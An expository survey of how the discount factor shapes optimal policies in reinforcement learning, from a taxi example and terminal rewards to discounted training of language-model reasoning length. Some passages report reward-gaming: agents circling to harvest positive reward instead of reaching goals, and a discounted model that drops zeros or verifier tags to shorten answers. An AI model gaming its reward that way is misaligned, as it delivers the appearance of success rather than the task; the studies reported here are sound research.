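As γ rises, the driver switches to the stand first in B, where it costs least, then in C, and finally in A, where it costs most. The switches correspond to interest rates of 618%, 91% and 27% per trip. These rates are unrealistically high for a driver who makes several trips a day and will still be working next week. But if γ is the chance that another trip follows each one, they describe a driver who expects to stop soon. The average number of trips left, including the next one, is about 1.2 at the first switch, 2.1 at the second and 4.7 at the third. A driver whose shift may end after any trip, and who has three trips left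 on average, should cruise in A and use the stands in B and C.

*Optimum Policy Regions for Markov Processes with Discounting* (Smallwood, 1966) gives a general procedure for finding such ranges, but the first switch here is easy to find by hand.

### Finding the first switch by hand

Let v_A, v_B and v_C be the values of the three towns for a driver who cruises everywhere. Each value is the average fare plus γ times the average value of the town where the trip ends:

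v_A = 8 + γ(v_A/2 + v_B/4 + v_C/4)

v_B = 16 + γ(v_A/2 + v_C/2)

v_C = 7 + γ(v_A/4 + v_B/4 + v_C/2)

Now suppose the driver is in B and uses the stand once before going back to cruising. This is worth 15 + γ(v_A/16 + 7v_B/8 + v_C/16). Setting it equal to v_B and collecting the terms gives

1 = (7γ/8)[v_B − (v_A + v_C)/2].

The left side is the income the driver gives up. The right side is the 7/8 chance of ending in B instead of one of the other two towns, multiplied by how much more B is worth than the average of those two, and discounted by one trip.

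Call the difference in brackets D. Averaging the equations for v_A and v_C, and writing m for (v_A + v_C)/2, gives

m = 7.5 + γ(3m/4 + v_B/4).

The equation for v_B is v_B = 16 + γm. Subtracting m from v_B leaves

D = 8.5 − γD/4, so D = 34/(4 + γ).

Putting this into the break-even condition gives 8(4 + γ) = 238γ, so γ = 32/230 = 16/115, or about 0.139, which Hordijk and colleagues round to 0.14.

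Comparing a single visit to the stand is enough. If using it once leaves the value unchanged, using it every time does too, because each visit replaces one choice with another of equal value.

The driver should still cruise in the other towns, A and C. At γ = 0.139, the better position that the stand provides is worth only about 0.59 in C and 0.54 in A, far below its costs of 3 and 5.25. Changing the action in either town alone therefore cannot improve the policy, and a policy in a Markov decision process is optimal if no such single change improves it.

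### How one investment makes the next worthwhile

The same method gives the other two switches, with new values for the towns each time. In C the condition is

3 = γ[(v_B − v_A)/8 + 3(v_B − v_C)/8],

where the driver now uses the stand in B and cruises elsewhere. It holds at γ ≈ 0.524. In A the condition is

5.25 = γ[7(v_B − v_A)/16 + (v_B − v_C)/16],

where the driver uses the stands in B and C. It holds at γ ≈ 0.789.

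Between the first switch and the last, the advantage of being in B instead of A grows from about 7.7 to 13.5. It grows because a driver at the stand in B usually stays in B, so arriving there leads to several good fares instead of one. The stand in B thus makes the other stands more worthwhile to use.

If B had no stand, every trip from there would take the driver out of B. Solving the equations for that case shows that the best action in C switches at about γ = 0.81 and that the driver should cruise in A at every γ. The cost of using the stand in A and the chances of reaching B from it are the same in both problems, but the amount the driver can earn after getting there differs. An estimate of whether an investment is worthwhile can therefore be wrong if it assumes that the agent's later actions stay the same.

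The last switch has little effect on the driver's total income. Bricker solves the problem at γ = 0.833, where using the stand everywhere is optimal. Starting from A, that policy is worth 68.37. Cruising in A and using the other two stands is worth 67.68, about 1% less, while cruising everywhere is worth about 54.4, roughly a fifth less.

### Trips that take different amounts of time

So far, one step has meant one trip, however long it takes. Bricker points out that Howard's model does not account for differences in duration, and adds illustrative times. Finding a passenger in A takes 15 minutes by cruising and 20 at the stand. The corresponding times are 10 and 25 minutes in B, and 20 and 25 in C. Driving takes 10 minutes within a town and 20 or 30 between towns.

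With these times, using the stand everywhere earns $0.3583 per minute, while cruising in A and using the stands in B and C earns $0.3594. The second policy earns the most per minute, even though it earns less per trip. A trip from the stand in A takes 41.25 minutes on average, including the wait, compared with 32.5 for cruising, and the better position does not quite make up for the extra time.

Cruising in A earns the most per hour in the long run, but it isn't optimal for any γ close to 1 if the discount applies once per trip. If the discount applied every minute instead, cruising in A would be optimal for γ close enough to 1, because the choice would then depend on income per minute.

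## Ending an episode or prolonging it under a constant reward per step

The taxi driver takes trips forever. If a task can end, the agent may be able to choose when to end it, and the discount factor can determine whether the agent ever does. An episode is one run of such a task. A living reward is a constant reward, positive or negative, that the agent receives at every step until the episode ends. A terminal reward is one that the agent receives once, at the end of the episode.

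Suppose a machine earns its owner 1 per step, and the owner can sell it at any time for 10. On the step of the sale, the owner receives 10 instead of 1, and nothing afterwards. With a living reward r and a terminal reward T, continuing forever is worth r/(1 − γ) and stopping now is worth T. Continuing is therefore better when

r > (1 − γ)T.

The owner could also sell after n more steps, which is worth

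r(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) + γ^n T.

The return from receiving r for n steps and then T is a weighted average of r/(1 − γ) and T, with weights 1 − γ^n and γ^n, so it can't be higher than both. The best plan is therefore to stop immediately or never to stop, unless the two are equally good. The same formula applies if the terminal reward is at a goal n steps away and the agent receives r at each step on the way. Whether going to the goal is better than collecting r forever doesn't depend on the distance, though the difference in return does.

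The two choices have equal value at γ = 1 − r/T, which is 0.9 for the machine. An owner with a lower γ sells it, and one with a higher γ keeps it forever. If γ is interpreted as the probability that the machine survives each step, the owner should keep it if it will run for more than ten steps on average.

Now suppose the machine costs 1 per step to keep and 20 to dismantle, so r = −1 and T = −20. The break-even discount factor is again 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, but this time a patient owner, with a discount factor above 0.95, dismantles the machine, and a less patient one keeps it.

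| γ | Earn 1 per step forever | Sell for 10 | Better | Pay 1 per step forever | Pay 20 to stop | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | sell | −5 | −20 | keep paying |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | both | −10 | −20 | keep paying |
| 0.95 | 20 | 10 | keep | −20 | −20 | both |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10 | keep | −100 | −20 | stop |

Raising γ gives more weight to an endless stream of rewards, whether positive or negative, but doesn't change the value of an immediate terminal reward. Accepting a loss of 20 to stop is an investment like those in the previous section. It avoids the loss of 1 due on the same step, so the net loss is 19, and the investment rule gives 19/(19 + 1), again 0.95.

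The optimal choice switches as γ changes only if r and T have the same sign and T is larger in absolute value. If the machine earns 5 per step and sells for 3, the owner should keep it at every γ. If it costs 5 per step to keep and 3 to dismantle, the owner should dismantle it at every γ. With one constant reward per step and one terminal reward, the optimal choice switches at most once, but a plan whose rewards are negative, then positive, then negative again can produce two switches.

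### When ending gives nothing

If the terminal reward is zero, the condition for prolonging the episode becomes r > 0. It doesn't depend on γ, because γ changes the size of the discounted sum of per-step rewards but not its sign. An agent that receives 0.001 per step should prolong the episode at any discount factor, and one that loses 0.001 per step should end it as soon as possible.

If a designer specifies no terminal reward, it is in effect zero. If the living reward is positive, no choice of γ then makes finishing optimal. To change that, the designer has to change the living reward or add a positive terminal reward.

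### Adding a constant to every reward

In an endless task, adding a constant b to every reward changes the value of every policy equally. An episode of n steps gains only

b + γb + … + γ^(n−1)b = b(1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ).

This amount depends on n, so a positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes. The table shows how much an episode gains if b = 1.

| γ | 10 steps | 20 steps | Endless |
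|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.56 | 18.21 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | no finite value |

At γ = 0.5, ten extra steps add only 0.002 to the discounted return, compared with 8.6 at γ = 0.99. The same constant reward can therefore change what an agent does when γ is high but makes almost no difference when γ is low.

For the machine that earns 1 per step and sells for 10, adding b to every reward, including the sale price, moves the break-even discount factor from 0.9 to 9/(10 + b). It falls to 0.82 if b = 1 and to 0.6 if b = 5. If b is below −1, selling is best at every γ.

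Subtracting the average reward from every reward can make an agent learn faster, but in tasks that end it can also change which policy is best. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, show that for any γ below 1, giving the terminal state a value of −b/(1 − γ) instead of zero exactly corrects for subtracting b from every reward. They derive this by treating the shift as a shaping reward computed from a constant potential, which assigns the same number to every state except the terminal one.

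The correction works because a terminal state is equivalent to a state in which the agent stays forever and receives 0 per step. A constant shift has to apply to those zeros too. The return of every episode then falls by b/(1 − γ), however long the episode lasts, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If we add 1 to the machine's rewards instead of subtracting, the corrected sale price is 10 + 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, selling then gives 20, and so does keeping the machine, which now earns 2 per step. The break-even point is therefore back at 0.9. The correction depends on γ, and at γ = 0.99 the corrected sale price is 110.

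### Agents that learn from human feedback

Rewards can also be too positive because people tend to give them generously. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied agents whose only rewards came from a human trainer. The trainer watched the agent and pressed one key to give +1 and another to give −1. A program learned from these key presses to predict the reward for each action in each state, and the agent used the predictions as its rewards.

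Knox and Stone first looked at data from 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, a task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. All but one of the trainers gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive reward.

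This feedback isn't a constant living reward, but it can have the same effect. If an agent can return to where it started and receive a positive total on the way, it can repeat the loop forever. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. In a task that ends at the goal, a loop that averages 0.5 per step is worth about 1.7 at γ = 0.7, 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 its total grows without limit, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can make finishing worthwhile. (Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, an earlier paper, also put the value at 0.99 at about 50, but misprinted the sum behind it as 100.)

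In one experiment, Knox and Stone changed γ while keeping the rewards fixed. They used each set of reward predictions learned from the 19 mountain-car trainers to train new agents at 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Episodes stopped after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top. At γ = 1, agents performed as badly as possible with all 19 sets, and at γ = 0.99, they did so with 18. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained at γ = 1 on five of the sets, and all five were going around in circles.

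The original trainers had taught agents with γ = 0, which respond only to immediate reward. Knox and Stone point out that this may have led the trainers to reward each good move more than they would have with an agent with a higher γ.

In a second experiment, trainers therefore taught agents that already used the γ being tested. The task was to reach a goal in a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest path took 19 moves. Each of 42 people trained an agent with a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, until it had reached the goal five times or taken 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 reached the goal all five times significantly more often than those with γ = 0.9 or 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily have been due to chance. Each group had only seven to ten trainers.

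The trainers adapted to the agents, so the rewards differed along with γ. At γ = 0, all trainers gave more positive reward than negative, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative reward. One trainer of an agent with γ = 0.9 reported that only the punishment key had worked. Even so, 35 of the 42 sets of learned rewards contained at least one positive circuit. With any of those 35, an optimal agent with γ = 1 would never go to the goal.

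### Letting the task continue after the goal

Lowering γ is one way to stop the circling. Knox and Stone also tried keeping γ high and removing the end of the episode. When the agent reached the goal, it went back to the start and could keep earning reward, which counted toward the value of reaching the goal.

They repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers and the same five values of γ. Success was generally high at every γ below 1 and highest at 0.99, though the differences among those values were not significant. It was lower at γ = 1, where endless rewards have no finite total.

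The agents with a high γ had also learned more about the goal. Knox and Stone started the agents that had reached the goal five times during training from each of ten cells off the best path. Of the 19 with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 still found a way to the goal, compared with one of the 14 agents with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ. A low γ prevents circling, but the trainer then has to teach the agent each move, and the agent copes less well when something changes.

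Making every reward negative would also prevent circling, but it could encourage the agent to end the episode in the wrong way. Knox and Stone tested a grid with a pit closer to the start than the goal is. If falling in ends the episode and every step has a negative reward, the pit is the quickest way to stop the losses, so a patient agent may prefer it. The experiment kept γ at 0.99 and compared two versions, one in which the pit and the goal ended the episode and one in which both sent the agent back to the start. When the agent planned almost optimally, trainers were far more successful in the second version.

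In the version that did end, an agent with a weaker planner reached the goal ten times more often than one with a near-optimal planner. Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. Improving the planner could therefore make the results worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong objective more effectively.

Removing the end of the episode doesn't solve every problem with mostly positive feedback. In the original grid, the weaker planner still did much worse than the near-optimal one. The weaker planner mostly updated its estimates for states near the agent. The positive feedback made those states look better than distant ones it had never evaluated, so the agent stayed nearby. Since planning is bound to be imperfect in complex tasks, Knox and Stone recommend a low γ for current applications and reserve high values for research.

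### Survival bias in imitation learning

A similar problem appeared in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for moves with a higher D.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the reward formula used in adversarial imitation learning can favor long or short episodes whatever the expert does. Common algorithms implicitly gave zero reward after an episode ended. A common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it rewards the agent for staying in the episode. Another, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to finish early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020)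 calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can instead go back from state 2 to state 1, a move the expert never makes and for which the reward is close to zero. Let a be the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, and c the reward for moving to the goal. The expert's route is worth a + γc, while going back and forth forever is worth a/(1 − γ²). Looping is better when

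γa > (1 − γ²)c.

They use rewards of about 0.30 for a and 0.48 for c, which correspond to an agent that loops once before going to the goal. The break-even discount factor is then about 0.73. At γ = 0.5, the expert's route is worth 0.54 and the endless loop 0.40, while at γ = 0.99 the route is worth 0.77 and the loop about 15.

The rewards change as the agent learns, so 0.73 applies only at that stage. If the agent copied the expert exactly, D would be 1/2 for both moves, because the discriminator could not distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's. Then a and c would be equal, and looping would be better for any γ above about 0.62. At a typical γ of 0.99, the agent could therefore increase its return by switching from perfect imitation to looping.

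Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by also learning a reward for the state after the episode ends. If that reward is r_a per step, the last move brings an additional γr_a/(1 − γ). The discriminator is trained on data that includes this state for both the expert and the agent, so it can learn whether the expert finishes the task. For an agent that copies the expert exactly, every step then has the same reward, including the steps after the end. Going back to state 1 would only replace some of those rewards with zero, so the expert's route is best at every γ between 0 and 1.

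The experiments changed the rewards and did not compare values of γ. One used an untrained discriminator that always gave D = 1/2, so the reward −log(1 − D) was the same positive number at every step. With this reward and no demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, because staying upright is part of that task. In tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, an agent trained with the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. Learning a reward for the state after the episode ends fixed this.

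The remedy is less suitable for tasks that can end in several ways. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* notes that only some endings may count as success, and that the method does not distinguish these from the others. In the paper's tests, a version that learned only from the agent's latest attempts also needed more experience than the standard algorithm it was meant to improve.

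### Bonuses in reward functions written by language models

Language models can introduce the same problem when they write reward functions. Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026). In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

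All their training runs used γ = 0.99. At that value, a bonus of 0.02 per step forever is worth 2, so it would outweigh a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. If the agent had to turn on one step in four and got no bonus for turning, circling would still be worth about 1.5. At γ = 0.95, even a bonus on every step would be worth only 0.4.

However, Wang and colleagues did not test a lower γ, and the circling may have had another cause. Without extra rewards, agents completed the same task only 2.3% of the time, so they rarely found the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal can't learn that finishing is worth more than circling, whatever its γ.

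Wang and colleagues changed the reward function. After a short training run, their program sent the results to the language model, with a warning if the average reward was high but the agent rarely succeeded. The model then revised the function. Average success on the key-and-door task was 58% with functions written in one attempt and 98% with revised ones. However, the revision process also used better instructions. When both methods started from the same instructions, there was no reliable difference between them in tests with three language models on two tasks.

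The warning also gave false alarms. Hopper's normal reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, and the task has no final success to record. The program therefore counted every run as a failure with a high reward, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward function.

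## One reward at the end: speed, risk and the length of a language model's reasoning

In many tasks the agent receives only one reward, when it succeeds. If that reward is 1 and comes after n steps, it is worth γ^n.

If every route is certain to succeed after a known number of steps, the shortest route is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, because γ^n gets smaller as n grows. At γ = 1 every route is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to hurry unless each step also carries a penalty.

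The discount factor still affects how much more the shortest route is worth than longer ones. A route two steps longer is worth 75% less at γ = 0.5 but only 0.2% less at γ = 0.999, a difference a learning agent could easily miss.

### A sure arrival against a gamble

The best choice can depend on γ again once the length of a route is uncertain. Suppose one route always takes 10 steps. Another takes either 1 step or 25, with equal probability, for an average of 13. The two have equal value when

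γ^10 = (γ + γ^25)/2, or 1 + γ^24 = 2γ^9.

The only positive solution other than γ = 1 is about 0.957. The gamble is better when γ is below that value, although it takes longer on average.

| γ | Sure 10 steps | 1 or 25 steps | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.250 | gamble |
| 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.486 | gamble |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.614 | gamble |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.884 | sure route |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | both |

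This is because γ^n is convex in n, so each additional step of delay reduces the value by less than the one before. At γ = 0.9, arriving after 1 step instead of 10 adds 0.55 to the value, while arriving after 25 steps instead of 10 subtracts only 0.28.

A sure arrival is as good as the gamble if it takes 2 steps at γ = 0.5, 6.9 at γ = 0.9 or 12.3 at γ = 0.99. This equivalent time approaches the gamble's average of 13 steps as γ approaches 1. A sure route of 13 steps or more is therefore worse than the gamble at every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

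Taking the gamble is sensible if γ is read as the probability of surviving each step, even though it can look reckless. If the process has a 10% chance of ending at each step, the sure route, which takes ten steps, succeeds in time with probability 0.35, while the gamble, which has an even chance of finishing in one step, succeeds in time with probability 0.49.

Economists have studied the same choice in people. *Time lotteries and stochastic impatience* (DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2020) defines a time lottery as a fixed prize received on a random date. Anyone who maximizes expected discounted utility must be risk seeking over such lotteries, meaning that they prefer a random date to a sure date with the same average. But in an experiment with real payments, almost all subjects violated this rule.

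The convexity of γ^n therefore gives a discounted agent a preference for uncertain arrival times that many people do not share. DeJarnette and colleagues describe two kinds of model that fit their subjects better. One relaxes a standard axiom of expected utility across periods but keeps it within each period. The other gives up stochastic impatience, which extends ordinary impatience to lotteries. A designer who wants an agent's choices to depend only on the average arrival time can remove discounting and subtract a fixed amount of reward at each step. The agent would then take the sure route of 10 steps.

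### Routes that can fail

A gamble can also end in failure instead of a late success. If a route succeeds with probability p after n steps, and otherwise gives nothing, it is worth pγ^n. A fast route with success probability p₁ and n₁ steps then has the same value as a slower, more reliable one with p₂ and n₂ when

γ = (p₁/p₂)^(1/(n₂ − n₁)).

This is the rule for a small reward soon or a larger one later, with probabilities in place of rewards.

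Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal. It can take a staircase, which takes 5 steps but carries a 10% chance of falling and never arriving, or a safe ramp, which takes 30 steps. The two routes are equally good when the discount factor γ is 0.9^(1/25), about 0.996. At γ = 0.99, the staircase is worth 0.86 and the ramp 0.74, so the optimal robot accepts a 10% chance of failure to save 25 steps. At γ = 0.999, the staircase is worth 0.90 and the ramp 0.97, so the ramp is better.

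*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots near staircases and steep slopes, in tasks where reaching the goal matters more than travel time. If each action has a cost and there is no discounting, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal as long as at least one plan is certain to reach it. With a discount factor below 1, the optimal plan may risk never reaching the goal even when a certain plan exists, whether the designer uses action costs or a reward at the goal.

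### A grid with two exits and a cliff

A well-known teaching example from Berkeley, which runs on *gridworld.py* by DeNero and Klein, combines distance, reward and risk. The agent starts at the left end of a row of five cells, directly above a cliff where every cell gives −10 and ends the episode. A close exit gives +1 and a distant exit gives +10. The close exit is three moves away along the edge of the cliff, and the distant exit is five. Longer routes over the top of the grid take seven moves to the close exit and nine to the distant one.

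The noise setting is the probability that the agent slips sideways instead of moving as intended, split equally between the two sides. Swarthmore's *Project 3* asks students to choose the discount factor, the noise and the living reward to produce each of five behaviors, or to state that the behavior is impossible. Four of them combine one of the two exits with a route either along the cliff or away from it. The fifth is to avoid both exits and the cliff forever. The default settings are γ = 0.9, noise 0.2 and no living reward.

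*CS287 Fall 2019 Lecture 2*, a set of Berkeley slides, gives a solution for the first four using only two discount factors, 0.1 and 0.99, and two noise levels, 0 and 0.5. At both noise levels, the agent takes the close exit when γ is 0.1 and the distant one when γ is 0.99. The noise level determines whether it goes along the cliff. Without noise, the agent can't fall, so the shorter route is always better. In that case, the two exits have equal value when 10γ² = 1, or γ ≈ 0.316.

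If the noise is 0.01, changing γ alone produces all four behaviors in the grid, so γ affects more than the choice of exit.

| γ | Exit | Route |
|---|---|---|
| below about 0.25 | close | away from the cliff |
| 0.25 to 0.33 | close | along the cliff |
| 0.33 to 0.989 | distant | along the cliff |
| above 0.989 | distant | away from the cliff |

The most impatient and the most patient agents both avoid the cliff. For an agent with γ = 0.2, a fall could come on the next move, while the exit is at least three moves away, so discounting reduces the reward much more than the danger. An agent with γ = 0.995 avoids the cliff because the four extra moves barely reduce its discounted reward. Agents with intermediate values of γ accept a small risk of falling to arrive sooner.

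At the default noise of 0.2, the route along the cliff is too risky to be optimal at any γ. The optimal first move is always up, away from the cliff, and only the choice of exit changes, at about γ = 0.37. The fifth behavior, wandering forever, needs a positive living reward. Without one it is worth 0, which is less than a safe route to an exit is worth at any γ above 0.

A second grid in the same assignment shows that γ sometimes makes no difference. The agent starts next to an exit worth +1 and can cross a narrow bridge to one worth +10, with a drop of −100 on both sides. In the Rutgers copy of the assignment, students must get the agent to cross by changing either the discount factor from 0.9 or the noise from 0.2. Only lowering the noise works. With noise 0.2, every attempted move along the bridge has a 20% chance of ending in the drop, so crossing has a negative value at every γ above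 0.

### One reward for a correct answer

Language models trained to solve mathematics problems often face a task of the same form. The model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and usually writes out its reasoning before stating a final answer. A program called a verifier then gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model ends the episode by producing a special token.

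According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. A correct answer then earns the same reward after 200 tokens as after 10,000, although the longer one takes more time and computing power. With γ below 1, a shorter correct answer earns more.

Suppose a model can answer in 200 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 90% of the time. The two options have the same expected discounted reward when 0.8γ^200 = 0.9γ^1000, which gives γ = (8/9)^(1/800), or about 0.99985.

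| γ per token | 200 tokens, 80% correct | 1,000 tokens, 90% correct | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.107 | 0.00004 | short |
| 0.999 | 0.655 | 0.331 | short |
| 0.9998 | 0.769 | 0.737 | short |
| 0.9999 | 0.784 | 0.814 | long |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | long |

A γ of 0.99 preserves most of the value of a reward twenty steps away in a grid, but when applied per token, it leaves almost none of the value of a reward that comes after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At the break-even point, 1/(1 − γ) is about 6,800 tokens, several times the length of the longer answer.

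### Why a γ close enough to 1 should not cost accuracy

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right γ can shorten answers without making them less accurate. They consider a finite set of policies and a maximum response length, which makes each policy's value a polynomial in γ. Any two policies therefore have equal values either at every γ or at only finitely many. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, there is a last such point below γ = 1. Between that point and 1, the same policies stay optimal, which makes them Blackwell-optimal.

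These policies must also have the highest accuracy in the set. At γ = 1 a policy's value is simply its probability of a correct answer, and the values change continuously as γ approaches 1. Among equally accurate policies, the optimal one has the shortest correct answers on average. To see this, write ε for 1 − γ, p for the accuracy and L for the average length of a correct answer. For small ε, the value is approximately

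p(1 − ε(L − 1)).

The difference in p decides the comparison first, and L matters only if p is equal.

Ayoub and colleagues illustrate this with three policies. One guesses after two steps and is right with probability p. The other two are always right and finish after either three or four steps, but one finishes in three more often. The faster of these two is better than the slower at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, but whether it is better than guessing depends on γ. If p = 0.8 and the faster always-right policy takes three steps 80% of the time, guessing is better when γ is below about 0.83, and the faster always-right policy is better when γ is above that.

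The argument shows that a safe range exists but gives little information about where it is. Ayoub and colleagues derive an upper limit on the last switch, but even for a problem with three states, a known starting state and rewards of 0 or 1, that limit is less than 10^(−16) below 1. A language model's states include every possible text up to the maximum length, so the limit gives no usable value of γ there.

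The safe range can also be extremely narrow if accuracy rises smoothly with length. Suppose a model that reasons for L tokens is right with probability 0.9 − 0.5e^(−L/200). At γ = 0.9999 the best length is about 670 tokens, with an accuracy of 88.2%. At γ = 0.99999 it is about 1,130 tokens, with 89.8%. Because length comes in whole tokens and has a maximum, the best length reaches that maximum at some γ below 1. Any lower γ reduces accuracy, though perhaps by too little to notice.

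### Shorter answers from four models

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but did not discount the separate reward for correct formatting.

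They also left the final answer out of K. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1 point. The model sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed, or shortened its answer by dropping zeros from large numbers.

Ayoub and colleagues warn that a model can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason if it changes too fast. They therefore penalized the model for moving far from a recent copy of itself, updating that copy during training. Where needed, they also gave the discounted model more attempts or the undiscounted one fewer, so that both learned from a similar amount of text.

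The first four rows of the table are averages over three training runs. The last four rows are results for Phi-4 trained on a different set of mathematics problems.

| Test | Model | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3 8B | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
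| MATH | Qwen2.5 7B | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| MATH | Llama 3 8B | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| AMC 2023 | Phi-4 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| AIME 2025 | Phi-4 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Minerva | Phi-4 | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Olympiad | Phi-4 | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Answers became 13% to 22% shorter in the first four rows and 33% to 43% shorter for Phi-4. On the same tests as Phi-4, the fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, gave answers that were 14% to 22% shorter, and its accuracy rose on three tests and fell slightly on the fourth. The larger gains in accuracy are weak evidence that discounting makes models better at mathematics, because Phi-4's gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two of 30 problems on average, and the training collection included older AMC problems.

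Ayoub and colleagues chose γ in a way that makes a large loss of accuracy less likely. They tried several values, kept those with training accuracy at least as high as without discounting, and chose the one with the shortest answers. The results therefore show that each model had a suitable γ whose accuracy carried over to test problems, but not that any γ near 1 would have worked. Ayoub and colleagues do not list the values they selected for these runs.

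In a separate experiment, they varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the answers but could also reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

### One discount factor for easy and hard questions

Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) object in *Learning When to Think* that a single γ puts the same pressure on every question, regardless of how much reasoning the question needs. Ayoub and colleagues instead call discounting an instance-aware mechanism.

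Both descriptions are partly right. If a hard question requires 5,000 tokens to solve, the optimal model still uses them at any γ above 0, because a discounted success is worth more than a failure. A single γ therefore doesn't make all answers equally short. But suppose the model can guess the answer to a hard question in 200 tokens with a 20% chance of being right, or work for 10,000 tokens with a 60% chance of being right. At γ = 0.99985 the guess is worth 0.194 and the full attempt 0.134, so the optimal model guesses. The break-even γ is about 0.99989, which is higher than in the first example, even though the longer attempt triples the chance of success here and only raised it from 80% to 90% there.

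Kassenaar and colleagues also point out that GRPO can magnify tiny differences in discounted reward. The standard method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are all correct, four with 200 tokens and four with 210. At γ = 0.9999 their rewards differ by only 0.001, but after the division they become +1 and −1. A group of four correct and four wrong answers of equal length gives the same two values. GRPO therefore trains the model as strongly to save ten tokens as to answer correctly, however close γ is to 1. Kassenaar and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the division.

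Their own method uses different discount factors for different kinds of answer. The model begins each response by choosing one of three modes, and a correct answer of L tokens then earns the following reward.

| Mode | Reward for a correct answer | Best mode for answers of |
|---|---|---|
| NoThink | 1.3 × 0.99984^L | up to about 800 tokens |
| Short | 1.2 × 0.99994^L | about 800 to 3,000 tokens |
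| Long | 1 | more than about 3,000 tokens |

Kassenaar and colleagues used the break-even calculation in reverse. They fixed the lengths at which they wanted the modes to change and solved for γ. They also treated any answer as wrong if it exceeded 1,024 tokens in NoThink mode or 3,000 in Short mode.

They tested this on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, its answers became 41% shorter and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On GSM8K, answers became 76% shorter, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.1%. On the much harder AIME problems, where the model mostly used the Long mode, it used only 13% fewer tokens and its accuracy hardly changed.

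For comparison, Kassenaar and colleagues trained models that always used one mode. On MATH-500, the model that always used NoThink was 66.8% accurate, and the one that always used Short was 72.7% accurate. This supports the objection to treating all questions alike, but it doesn't isolate the effect of γ, because these models also had the token limits. They even removed the discount and the bonuses for the last third of training, to check that the three modes would remain without them. The experiment also didn't include a model trained with Ayoub and colleagues' method.

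### Charging for length directly

A more common way to shorten answers is to keep γ = 1 and subtract a penalty for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a simple form in which a correct answer of K tokens earns 1 − cK and a wrong answer earns 0. For a small c, this is close to discounting, because γ^K is approximately 1 − (1 − γ)K when K is much smaller than 1/(1 − γ).

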